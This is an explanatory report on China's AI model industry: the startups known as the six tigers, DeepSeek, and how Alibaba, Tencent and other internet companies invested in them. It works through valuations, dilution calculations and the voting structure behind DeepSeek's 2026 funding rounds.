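# China's internet companies, its AI startups and the race to superintelligence

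## The companies and what "AI 2.0" means

The Chinese companies that build general-purpose AI models are either large consumer internet companies, chiefly Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, or startups that do little else. The internet companies own shares in many of the startups and rent computing power to them. They also run chatbots that compete with the startups' own and hire from the same small pool of researchers.

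These ties developed after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next). Dozens of Chinese companies set out to build their own, and people in the industry soon called the new wave AI 2.0.

### From cameras to language models

The best-known promoter of the term "AI 2.0" is Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor and former president of Google China. In a column for Cyprus Mail (2023), he described AI 1.0 as a costly business of collecting and labelling data by hand for each task, with data sets and models isolated from each other. An AI 2.0 company instead trains one foundation model on a huge amount of unlabelled data and adapts it to many tasks. A system that matches faces at an airport gate cannot read contracts, but one language model can summarise a contract,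 draft an advertisement and write code. Lee had a commercial interest in the idea, since two months earlier, according to TechNode (2023), he had been recruiting and seeking money for his own model startup, now called 01.AI. The technical distinction is still sound, but the commercial promise was less certain, and investors who had lived through AI 1.0 had reason to be careful.

In China that earlier wave was mostly machine vision. SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu, which the press called the AI dragons, sold software that recognises faces and objects in images. According to Caixin's *China’s AI Quartet Walk Through the Valley of Death* (2021), the four held nearly 60% of the country's machine-vision market and had raised 50 billion yuan ($7.8 billion) from private funds over eight years. Between 2018 and 2020 they lost 13.3 billion yuan, equal to 85% of their combined revenue. Labour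 alone cost them 75% of revenue, because a system tuned for one customer needed reworking for the next. An engineer told the magazine that the workforce grew with every new order.

Their customers were a problem too. Security work made up 98% of Yitu's revenue in 2020 and more than 60% at CloudWalk and Megvii, and much of it depended on government budgets. Governments and big enterprises also pay slowly. Megvii's customers owed the company $22 million in 2017 and $220 million by mid-2019, according to KrASIA.

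Investors who hoped to cash out through the stock market mostly did badly. SenseTime, whose backers included Alibaba and SoftBank (Fortune, 2021), went public in Hong Kong at the end of 2021 after 12 private funding rounds. Its shares then lost more than 80% of their value, according to KrASIA's *To succeed, SenseTime must do more than just chase the AI hype*. In November 2024, Megvii, another Alibaba investment, gave up a five-year effort to list, according to Du and Yu's *Why China's Four Dragons of AI Vision in Vertical Fields Have Fallen* (2025). Investors learned from the wave to distrust private valuations that no public market has tested and revenue that grows only when headcount does.

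SenseTime did move into generative AI, which accounted for 79.9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* also reports the company's first profit since listing. That profit came with large gains in the value of its stakes in other companies, and SenseTime still lost 386 million yuan on its own adjusted measure.

### What a foundation model costs

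AI 2.0 replaces much of the cost of labour with the cost of computing. To train a model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips (for years mostly Nvidia's) for weeks or months. In June 2023 a computing company's co-founder told 林 that a month on a thousand-chip cluster, enough for one training cycle of a model like GPT-3, cost over $12 million (*"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, 2023). Methods have since improved, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 for $5.58 million, though that figure covers only the final run and leaves out salaries, experiments and failed attempts. A company's accounts give a better idea of the total cost. The startup Zhipu, whose corporate name in English was then Knowledge Atlas Technology, spent 3.18 billion yuan (roughly $450 million) on research and development in 2025, or 4.4 times its revenue, according to its *Annual Results Announcement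 for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Running a trained model to answer users, which engineers call inference, also costs money each time, so costs rise with use, which they barely do for ordinary software. Zhipu's cost of sales more than tripled in 2025, mainly because of computing fees, and its cloud business had a gross margin of only 18.9%. By August 2026 the company, now named Z.ai, was reporting in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* that inference costs exceed training costs. A startup in this business therefore needs a lot of cash years before it has much revenue, as well as someone to supply the machines, and an internet company with a cloud division can provide both.

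Zhipu's accounts also show that Lee's promise of one model serving many customers without the old rework went unmet for a long time. In 2025 Zhipu still took 73.7% of its revenue from customising models and installing them on customers' own machines, and the margin on that work fell from 66.0% to 48.8% as the company put more resources into delivery. The vision companies had followed a similar pattern. Only in the first half of 2026 did most revenue come from open-platform services, which customers reach over the internet and pay for by use. Their share was 86.5%. Zhipu lost about 4.4 yuan for each yuan of revenue in 2025, even on its own adjusted measure, compared with 0.85 yuan for the dragons in their worst-known years.

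### The war of a hundred models

Chinese founders expected a shakeout almost from the start. Colville, in *Hundred Model War*, traces one of the earliest uses of the phrase "war of a hundred models" to March 2023, when an unnamed entrepreneur predicted on a podcast that "ultimately a few" strong models would emerge. 林 cites a count of 79 models with more than a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) released by Chinese developers by 28 May 2023. CCID, a consultancy, counted about 130 model launches between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them in the first seven months of 2023, as BIIA reported. A senior Tencent executive used the phrase that September, when investors were already telling The Japan Times (2023) that a shakeout was close.

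The counts overstate the number of serious contenders. Regulators had to approve a model before its developer could offer it to the public, and they approved the first eight only in August 2023. The approved list later grew to 117, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Colville notes that more than 300 models existed by mid-2024, but government statisticians thought about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT, and many of those closely resembled one another. Paying customers were even scarcer. In mid-2023 SenseTime, a large and established company, had disclosed only a little over ten for its large models.

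In July 2024 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a conference in Shanghai that the war among model developers had caused "a huge waste of resources, especially computing power". Baidu stood to benefit from having fewer competitors, but he was right about the waste, because several dozen companies were each paying for training runs that produced much the same model.

The field narrowed when investors became choosy about which startups to keep funding. Jiang, in *China’s 4 new ‘AI tigers’*, lists Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as the first leading group, each worth more than $1 billion and backed by domestic technology giants, venture funds and state-backed investors. StepFun and 01.AI soon joined them, and the press settled on "six tigers" (or "six little dragons", which invites confusion with the vision companies). The label reflected fundraising, not model quality, and it quickly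 went out of date. In January 2025 01.AI announced that it would stop training the very largest models. Two months later, TechNode (2025) reported Lee's prediction that China's three main developers would be DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, which left out all six tigers, including his own company. By August 2026 the six were on entirely different paths, according to the investor 凌霄 (2026) in *AI六小虎的分水岭* ("The watershed of the six AI tigers"). Zhipu and MiniMax were listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, while Baichuan was putting its resources into medicine.

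| Company | Founder | Founded | City | Main model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tang Jie, with other Tsinghua University researchers | 2019 | Beijing | GLM |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | 2021–22 | Shanghai | abab, later MiniMax-M |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | 2023 | Beijing | Kimi |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan | 2023 | Beijing | Baichuan |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | 2023 | Beijing | Yi |
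| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | 2023 | Shanghai | Step |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | 2023 | Hangzhou | DeepSeek V and R series |

(MiniMax registered its holding company in June 2021 and began research in January 2022, hence the double date.)

Two of the companies in the table predate ChatGPT. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and SenseTime veterans founded MiniMax, so some of the people in the second wave came from the first, which had not lived up to its promise. Those who founded companies in 2023 tended to be established figures. Jiang came from Microsoft, and Wang had built the search engine Sogou.

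### Why DeepSeek was not a tiger

Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer and access to its machines. High-Flyer is a hedge fund in Hangzhou that Liang had co-founded, and it trades shares with machine-learning models. It built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own research in 2021, before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China in October 2022.

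So DeepSeek started with the two things that the other startups went to the internet companies to get. It held no venture funding rounds in those years, so it had no headline valuation and did not obviously belong on a list of startups worth over a billion dollars. It also did not spend heavily on winning users. Most people outside the industry first heard of it in January 2025, when its R1 model and a free app drew worldwide attention. In *DeepSeek’s Success Contrasts With China AI Startups’ Struggles*, Osawa contrasted that technical success with the position of the six startups, which by then faced "a real test for survival".

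DeepSeek had no internet company behind it, but it depended on a rich parent that happened to have bought chips early and didn't run a competing chatbot. This one case isn't enough to conclude that Chinese startups do better without an internet company's backing.

### The internet companies

Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, runs China's best-known shopping sites and a large cloud business, and develops the Qwen family of models. It has also been the most active investor in other model developers, and MERICS counted at least five leading startups among its holdings. Alibaba both invested in 01.AI and supplied some of the Nvidia chips that Lee's team used for training, Fortune (2024) reported.

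ByteDance owns the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok. Its chatbot and main model family are both called Doubao, and it sells cloud computing through Volcano Engine. Tencent, in Shenzhen, owns the messaging app WeChat and one of the world's largest games businesses. Its models are called Hunyuan, a name it recently shortened to Hy. Baidu runs China's closest equivalent to Google's search engine, and in 2023 its Ernie chatbot led the first batch of approved models. Tencent and Baidu also rent out cloud computing. All four companies can fund model-building from their older businesses, and each can offer new products to its hundreds of millions of existing users.

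Three other companies matter less as funders of startups but do build models. Meituan, the food-delivery company, makes the LongCat models. Kuaishou, a short-video rival of Douyin, is best known for its video generator, Kling. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, calls its models MiMo. For American readers, Osawa's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares such newcomers to Apple or DoorDash deciding to train language models from scratch. The war of a hundred models thinned out the startups but didn't stop big companies from joining in. Though Xiaomi was a latecomer, its MiMo-V2.5 had the most traffic at the end of July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash was second and Tencent's Hy3 third, according to the column *Big AI keeps making the same mistake about Chinese AI companies* (2026). Such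 rankings change daily and miss most use inside China.

### The crackdown on platforms

In the years just before AI 2.0, buying into young companies had become risky for the platforms. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was to begin, and a week later they published draft antitrust rules for internet platforms. That December they fined Alibaba and a Tencent subsidiary 500,000 yuan each for not submitting past acquisitions for merger review. The fines were small, but they challenged the platforms' long-standing practice of treating deals as exempt from merger review if they ran through an offshore structure, in which a holding company outside China controls a Chinese business. The regulator's final rules of February 2021 made such deals subject to review.

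Much larger penalties followed. The regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021 for pressing merchants to sell only on its sites, and in July it blocked Tencent's plan to merge two game-streaming companies. Officials said they aimed to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase that could cover almost any purchase by a platform.

The companies cut back their investments. Tencent handed most of its stake in the retailer JD.com to its own shareholders in December 2021, and in November 2022 it announced that it would do the same with most of its Meituan shares. ByteDance broke up its strategic investment team in January 2022. Regulation was one cause, along with slowing growth and a steep fall in technology shares, and nobody can say exactly how many deals the crackdown prevented. But the platforms had been among the country's biggest investors in startups,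 and for more than two years they had a strong reason not to be seen investing.

Regulatory pressure on the internet companies eased in July 2023. Regulators closed the Ant case with a fine of about 7.1 billion yuan, Premier Li Qiang met platform executives, and the state planning agency publicly praised Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan for investing in chips and other advanced technology. By then, Moonshot, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun were a few months old and needed money.

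## How internet companies buy stakes in the startups

Alibaba bought the most stakes. Between September 2023 and March 2024, it invested in five of the six tigers, all but StepFun. Other investors joked that it was collecting stamps, according to 华尔街见闻's *76亿押注长鑫，阿里投资之变*, an article first published on a Tencent news site. Tencent invested in most of the same companies, sometimes before Alibaba did, and Ant, Meituan and Xiaomi bought stakes in some of them.

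In a typical deal, the startup issues new shares to the investor and keeps the cash. The two sides agree on what the company is worth before the money arrives (the pre-money valuation). Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation, and an investor's stake is its payment divided by that figure. In early 2024 Moonshot raised $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $1.5 billion, Osawa and Liu reported in The Information, so the new investors together got 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40% of the company. Investors in startups usually receive preferred stock, which entitles them to their money back ahead of ordinary shareholders if the startup is sold or closes down.

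### Who owns what

| Date | Investor | Startup | Amount | Valuation | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meituan, Tencent, Xiaomi | Zhipu | – | – | Meituan 4.27% before listing |
| September 2023 | Alibaba Cloud | Zhipu | 1.2 billion yuan | over $1 billion | – |
| September 2023 | Ant | Zhipu | 0.44 billion yuan | over $1 billion | – |
| October 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi | Baichuan | part of $300 million | over $1 billion | – |
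| November 2023 | Alibaba Cloud | 01.AI | – | over $1 billion | – |
| February 2024 | Alibaba | Moonshot | about $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | about 36% |
| Before March 2024 | Tencent | MiniMax | – | – | 2.6% in late 2025 |
| March 2024 | Alibaba | MiniMax | part of at least $600 million | over $2.5 billion | 13.66% in December 2025 |
| August 2024 | Tencent | Moonshot | part of $300 million | $3.3 billion | – |
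| December 2024 | Tencent | StepFun | part of several hundred million dollars | – | – |
| May 2026 | Meituan | Moonshot | part of about $2 billion | over $20 billion | – |
| July 2026 | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Kling (Kuaishou) | part of over 19 billion yuan | $15 billion pre-money | – |

(A dash marks a missing figure. "Part of" means that the amount is for the whole round.)

Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is the largest in the table and the best documented. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* says the company invested "a total of approximately US$0.8 billion" in Moonshot during the year to March 2024, for about 36% in preferred stock. At the post-money valuation of $2.5 billion given in press accounts of the round, $0.8 billion would buy only 32%, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. The word "total" suggests that Alibaba bought in more than one step and paid less for some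 of its shares.

Alibaba held 13.66% of MiniMax on 15 December 2025, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. The games company miHoYo held 6.4% and Tencent held 2.6%, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. These figures come from the prospectus MiniMax published before listing in Hong Kong. Yicai wrongly calls these investors controlling shareholders. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) uses that term only for the founder, Yan Junjie, and his holding companies.

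Alibaba's percentage stake in MiniMax has changed since then. It bought more shares at MiniMax's January 2026 listing as a cornerstone investor, meaning it committed to buy before the public sale opened, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026). In July, MiniMax sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each, raising about HK$9.5 billion and reducing the percentage held by every shareholder who didn't buy.

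When Zhipu listed, China Daily (2026) reported that the company's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds. Meituan's reported 4.27% stake is less certain because it comes from a summary of the listing by saranormous that has at least one figure badly wrong. The summary puts Zhipu's research spending for the first half of 2025 at about $22 million, while Zhipu itself reported roughly $450 million for the full year.

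### Why rivals share the same startups

Alibaba has become more willing to share a startup with Tencent. In 2014 it asked Meituan, in which it held about 7%, to drop Tencent's WeChat Pay and accept only Alipay. Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, refused, and Alibaba sold its shares over the next two years for about $900 million. 华尔街见闻 estimates that they would have been worth more than 150 billion yuan at Meituan's peak. When Tencent bought into Moonshot in August 2024, Alibaba was the startup's largest institutional shareholder and did not try to block the investment. Both companies then invested in later rounds.

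Part of the explanation is bargaining power. One investor told the outlet that good projects had become scarce and everyone was chasing the same few, so the big companies could no longer make a startup choose between them. The law had also changed. Alibaba's 2021 antitrust fine was for demanding exclusivity from merchants, not from companies it had invested in, but it made a similar demand to a startup a foolish risk. Having a second internet company as a shareholder also gives a startup another source of cash and makes it less dependent on the first.

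The internet companies also didn't know which startup would win, or whether any would. *一把爆赚千亿，阿里投遍AI* (新立场, 2026) describes Alibaba's recent stakes as a hedge. If its own Qwen models fall behind, Alibaba still owns part of whoever overtakes them. In the smartphone years, Alibaba tended to buy a minority stake in a company, then control, then the rest, and fold the business into its own, as it did with the food-delivery service Ele.me. It has not done this with Moonshot, which keeps its own managers, products and customers.

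This kind of hedge can still miss an important company. Alibaba had invested in five of the six tigers, but not in DeepSeek, which upset the market in January 2025. Alibaba denied rumours that it would buy 10% of DeepSeek at a $10 billion valuation.

### What Alibaba wants

In Alibaba's *Letter from our Chairman and our CEO* (2024), Joe Tsai and Eddie Wu told shareholders that the company was spending on AI to explore the path to AGI, improve shopping and other consumer services, and sell more cloud computing. The last reason best explains the stakes, because each successful model company is a potential large cloud customer, whoever owns it. The letter concerns AI spending in general and does not mention Moonshot, but the deals fit this reasoning. Alibaba's cloud division made the investments in Zhipu and 01.AI, and Alibaba paid for part of its stakes in computing time instead of cash.

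The stakes were also cheap for a company of Alibaba's size. The $0.8 billion was less than 4% of the $21.6 billion in free cash flow that Alibaba generated in the year it bought into Moonshot. It spent $12.5 billion buying back its own shares that same year.

For the last quarter of the fiscal year to March 2026, Alibaba reported 40% growth in its cloud division's sales to outside customers, with AI products making up 30% of those sales. It is unclear how much of this came from startups that Alibaba part-owns. By early 2024, Tsai had said that the division hosted half of China's generative AI companies, according to *Alibaba joins Silicon Valley peers like Microsoft in placing big bets* (Zhang, 2024). Many of them were therefore customers in which Alibaba held no stake, and its investments probably secured a few very large accounts rather than creating the demand.

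Alibaba is both an investor in Moonshot and a competitor. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and about two days later it ran short of computing power and stopped taking new individual subscribers. Alibaba stood to gain from K3's popularity as a shareholder and, if Moonshot rented the extra machines from it, as a supplier. In the same week, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, a competitor to K3.

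Alibaba also pays MiniMax to use its models. It paid only $341,244 in 2025 and $501,704 in the first half of 2026, but in August MiniMax asked its shareholders to raise the ceiling on these sales to $7.5 million for 2026 and $33 million for 2028. The two companies plan to use MiniMax's speech models in Alibaba's media services and its text models in Alibaba's software. Even $33 million would be too small for access to models to have been Alibaba's main reason for investing.

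### What Tencent wants

Alibaba's investments center on its cloud business and Tencent's on WeChat's users, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Fights Tencent for Dominance Over AI in China* (2025). WeChat handles messages, payments, games and small programs made by outside companies, and Tencent earns more when people spend more time and buy more there. A startup with a popular assistant could offer it to those users, and Tencent would gain a friendly supplier and learn early what people want from AI.

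An internet company gains little extra access to a startup's technology by buying a stake if the startup publishes its models. In February 2025 Tencent put DeepSeek's R1 model into its own chatbot, Yuanbao, and soon afterwards into other products. Tencent owned no part of DeepSeek at the time and did not need to, because anyone could download the model's weights.

Financial return may be the better explanation. Tencent has long taken minority stakes and left founders to run their companies, and it made a lot of money this way before the crackdown on platforms. Its 2.6% stake in MiniMax is too small to give it much influence but could still earn a large return. Meituan and Xiaomi are probably also investing for the return, as neither has a large cloud business that needs customers, though both build models and could learn from the companies they back.

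The paper gains have been very large, but the headline figures overstate the returns from model startups. 华尔街见闻 estimates that Alibaba invested about 36 billion yuan in outside AI companies over three years and had unrealised gains of more than 210 billion yuan by July 2026. Well over half of that gain came from its 7.6 billion yuan investment in CXMT, which makes memory chips that data centres need and does not develop language models.

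### Why ByteDance built its own

ByteDance does not appear in the table. Alibaba builds Qwen and still invests in Qwen's rivals, so having a model of its own doesn't explain why ByteDance is absent.

Timing was probably one reason. ByteDance had already broken up its strategic investment team when the model startups began raising money in 2023. It also had less need of the startups as customers. Its Doubao chatbot, which had about 100 million users by March 2025, kept its servers busy, and its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, mostly sold ByteDance's own models. In 2025 Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the use of large models on China's public clouds, against 27% for Alibaba, according to the research firm IDC.

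ByteDance grew by writing better recommendation software than its competitors, and it has treated language models as another engineering problem to solve in-house. It gathered the work into a division called Seed and hired Wu Yonghui, a former vice president at Google DeepMind, to lead it. Baidu financed some young AI companies but put most of its effort into its own model, Ernie, Zhang reported.

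Unlike Alibaba, ByteDance did not hedge by buying stakes in AI startups. It has lost few cloud sales as a result so far, but it also does not profit when a company like Moonshot rises in value.

### Moonshot from $300 million to $50 billion

Investors valued Moonshot at $300 million in 2023, when it had about 40 employees and raised its first $60 million. Alibaba's funding round increased the valuation to $2.5 billion within a year. Tencent and the venture firm Gaorong Capital invested at a $3.3 billion valuation in August 2024.

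Moonshot next raised money more than a year later, in late 2025, at a pre-money valuation of $3.8 billion, only 15% above its valuation after the previous round. In the meantime, DeepSeek had taken the attention, and Moonshot's Kimi chatbot had fallen in the usage rankings.

Moonshot then closed three rounds in January and February 2026, at valuations that rose from $10 billion to about $18 billion, and Meituan led a fourth in May at just over $20 billion, according to 龙 in *报道：月之暗面启动新一轮融资、剑指300亿美元估值，半年估值翻七倍*. The May round brought in about $2 billion of new cash, so if the earlier $18 billion was a post-money figure, existing shares had hardly gained value. Meanwhile, Moonshot's annualized revenue doubled from $100 million in early March to $200 million in April.

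In July Moonshot released K3 and raised $3.5 billion, more than the $1 billion to $2 billion it had sought. The round valued it at $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Other reports, including *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026), give $31.5 billion. The two figures are consistent if $31.5 billion was the value before the new money and $35 billion the value after it. The $35 billion valuation was about 117 times June's annualized revenue of $300 million, although one person familiar with the company said that daily sales rose at least sixfold after K3 came out.

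Moonshot opened another round almost immediately, at a $50 billion valuation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). The company had reached that valuation by early October, Kitson (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*. Later that month, the Thai news site Post Today (2026) described the round as closed. None of the three reports gives the amount raised.

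### What happened to Alibaba's 36%

Alibaba's Moonshot shares were worth less in July 2026 than the $12.6 billion you get by multiplying its original 36% stake by Moonshot's $35 billion valuation. Moonshot issued new shares in every round after Alibaba's, and Alibaba's percentage fell each time unless it bought enough of them. After each round, the earlier shares make up a fraction of the company equal to the pre-money valuation divided by the post-money valuation. After Tencent's round that fraction was 3.0 ÷ 3.3, or 90.9%, which would have cut Alibaba's stake from 36% to 32.7% if it bought none of the new shares.

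The table repeats the step for each round, assuming Alibaba bought nothing further. It treats every valuation as post-money. The $14 billion valuation for the second round of 2026 is a guess; that round fell between the $10 billion and $18 billion rounds.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Share left to earlier holders | Alibaba's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | – | 36.0% |
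| August 2024 | $0.3 billion | $3.3 billion | 90.9% | 32.7% |
| Late 2025 | $0.5 billion | $4.3 billion | 88.4% | 28.9% |
| Early 2026, first | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | 95.0% | 27.5% |
| Early 2026, second | $0.7 billion | $14 billion (guess) | 95.0% | 26.1% |
| Early 2026, third | $0.7 billion | $18 billion | 96.1% | 25.1% |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion | 90.0% | 22.6% |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | 90.0% | 20.3% |

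Alibaba would then have owned 20.3% of a $35 billion company, a stake worth about $7.1 billion, which is $5.5 billion less than the undiluted figure. The guess about that round's value has little effect, because any value between $10 billion and $18 billion leaves the final stake between 19.9% and 20.6%.

The missing $5.5 billion is not a loss, because dilution leaves a holder with a smaller share of a company that has more cash. If the new investors pay a fair price, the two effects cancel out when they invest. Alibaba paid about $0.8 billion, so even the diluted stake would be worth almost nine times its cost. At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, it would be worth about $10.2 billion, however much the new investors put in.

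The 20% estimate assumes no further purchases, but 龙 reports that Alibaba and Tencent both bought more shares at the $10 billion valuation, and 华尔街见闻 reports that they invested together in three successive rounds. So 20% is best read as a minimum, provided that Alibaba hasn't sold any shares. If Alibaba had bought the whole round at that valuation and nothing else, it would have held about 24% in July. Articles that month still quoted 36%, which is almost certainly out of date.

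### Kling, a competitor's spin-off

In July 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all agreed to take stakes in Kling, the video-generation business of Kuaishou. Unlike an independent startup, Kling is controlled by a large internet company that competes with all three investors for users' time and advertisers' money. Kuaishou keeps about 68% of Kling after the round.

Kling raised more than 19 billion yuan (roughly $2.7 billion) at a pre-money valuation of $15 billion, according to 新立场. The new investors together would own about 15%, so none of them can have bought much influence. Alibaba, one of those investors, will share in any rise in Kling's value but can't decide where Kling rents its computing power or how it sells its product.

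Alibaba had already invested in other AI video companies, including Aishi and Shengshu, according to 华尔街见闻's *阿里合计持股长鑫科技近5%，超过董事长朱一明*. Alibaba also develops its own video models. It had extended its practice of collecting stakes in AI startups to companies that make video models. The deal was less of a departure for Tencent, which had backed Kuaishou itself years before.

A shared rival, ByteDance, may have made the investment easier to accept. ByteDance owns Douyin, which is larger than Kuaishou, and sells a strong video generator. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would rather not see ByteDance dominate the market for video generators, and a well-funded Kling makes that less likely. But none of the three has given this as its reason, and the prospect of a profit would be enough to explain the purchase. Kuaishou got its competitors to fund an expensive business while giving up little control of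 it.

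## Who controls the startups after the money comes in

DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan (roughly $23 billion) in two funding rounds in 2026, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls more than 99% of the votes. Tencent invested 20 billion yuan, more than three times what Alibaba had paid for its Moonshot stake, and got no votes. Few startups could get such terms, but the case shows that the size of an internet company's investment is a poor guide to its control over a startup.

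### The first round, June 2026

Liang's hedge fund had funded DeepSeek from its profits since 2023. DeepSeek began seeking outside money in April 2026 and closed its first round in June with just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang himself invested about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*. JD.com, the games company NetEase and the venture firm IDG Capital each invested 3 billion.

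Venture investors normally buy shares directly in the startup, and often get a board seat and a contractual right to veto some decisions, such as a sale of the company. DeepSeek made its outside investors put their money into a limited partnership, which bought the DeepSeek shares. In a Chinese limited partnership, the limited partners supply money and share the gains, while a general partner runs the partnership and casts its votes. The general partner is a small company called Hangzhou Chengce, and Liang owns 99% of it.

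The investors also agreed not to sell for five years, though the lock-up ends early if DeepSeek goes public. In return they got privileged financial information and priority in later rounds. Liang's team checked the identities of the people and companies behind each investment fund, so that shares wouldn't end up with unknown holders. A person close to Liang told the press that the lock-up was meant to screen out investors who wanted a quick exit.

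Only the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, was exempt from these terms. It invested about 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up period.

Reports of the valuation differ. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, gives $52 billion to $59 billion, while Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cites a source who put it at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) after the investment. The company register supports the low end. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), the partnership received 8.52% of DeepSeek and the state fund 0.28%. Together they paid about 31 billion yuan for 8.8%, which implies a valuation of about 350 billion yuan, or $52 billion.

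### What Liang's 20 billion yuan bought

The share records don't support the claim by Jiang and others that Liang used his own investment to keep control of DeepSeek so that it could go on pursuing AGI. Shortly before the round, Liang raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿*. After the round he held 31.0078%, a figure DeepSeek supplied for another company's stock market filing, as 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026) reported. Selling 8.8% of the company to outsiders turns 34% into 31.0%, so Liang's direct stake shrank as much as it would have if he had bought nothing. The older partnership through which he holds most of his other shares shrank in the same proportion.

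Liang's 20 billion yuan probably paid for the earlier increase in his stake from 1% to 34%, but no published document confirms this. He didn't need to invest the money to stay in charge, because outsiders bought less than 9% of DeepSeek and he also controls the votes on nearly all of their shares.

### The second round, autumn 2026

DeepSeek was seeking investment again by mid-July. It first sought 50 billion yuan but raised 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion). Investors wanted more shares than were on offer, and computing was getting more expensive. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

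The new investors went into a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which has the same general partner as the first. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the general partner's share of Chengyan fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when 31 outside partners joined, but the general partner still runs it. The outside partners again have no votes in DeepSeek. The five-year lock-up is documented for the first round, but it is unclear whether it applies to the second.

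DeepSeek registered the new shares on 17 November. The stakes below come from 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

| Registered shareholder | Stake | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en (older partnership) | 49.7020% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.6041% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second-round investors) | 17.2650% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first-round investors) | 7.0364% | Liang |
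| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.3925% | The fund |

Liang therefore controls 99.6% of the votes. His share of the company's value is much smaller, because other people own parts of the partnerships. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts it at 67.42%. DoNews estimated 84.29% before the first round. The two rounds would have diluted that to about 63%, so at least one of these estimates is slightly wrong.

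The outside investors together own 24.7% of DeepSeek, so they couldn't have outvoted Liang even with ordinary votes. They also couldn't have blocked the biggest decisions, such as changing the company's articles or issuing new shares. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for these, so blocking one takes more than a third of the votes. Giving up votes therefore mattered less than giving up the board seats and vetoes that the investors would normally have negotiated by contract.

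Some of DeepSeek's investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned that almost nothing was negotiable, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. Investors also received little information about the company. One investor that several funds wanted to bring in failed DeepSeek's vetting.

### How much of DeepSeek Tencent owns

Tencent has paid 20 billion yuan for about 4% of DeepSeek, which it holds indirectly. It supplied 9.5653% of the money in Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so its stake through Chengyan is 1.65%, for which it paid about 10 billion yuan. Tencent also owns about a third of the first-round partnership, which adds another 2.3%.

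The same method gives the other investors' stakes. The second-round amounts for China Mobile, Citic Securities, NetEase, Meituan and China Telecom are calculated from their shares of Chengyan.

| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) | Share of DeepSeek | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 4.0% | 0 |
| CATL and affiliated funds | 5 | 10 | 2.8% | 0 |
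| Monolith (venture firm) | 3 | 7.5 | 1.9% | 0 |
| China Mobile | – | 8 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Citic Securities | – | 8 | 1.3% | 0 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 | 1.1% | 0 |
| JD.com | 3 | – | 0.7% | 0 |
| Meituan (affiliated fund) | – | 3 | 0.5% | 0 |
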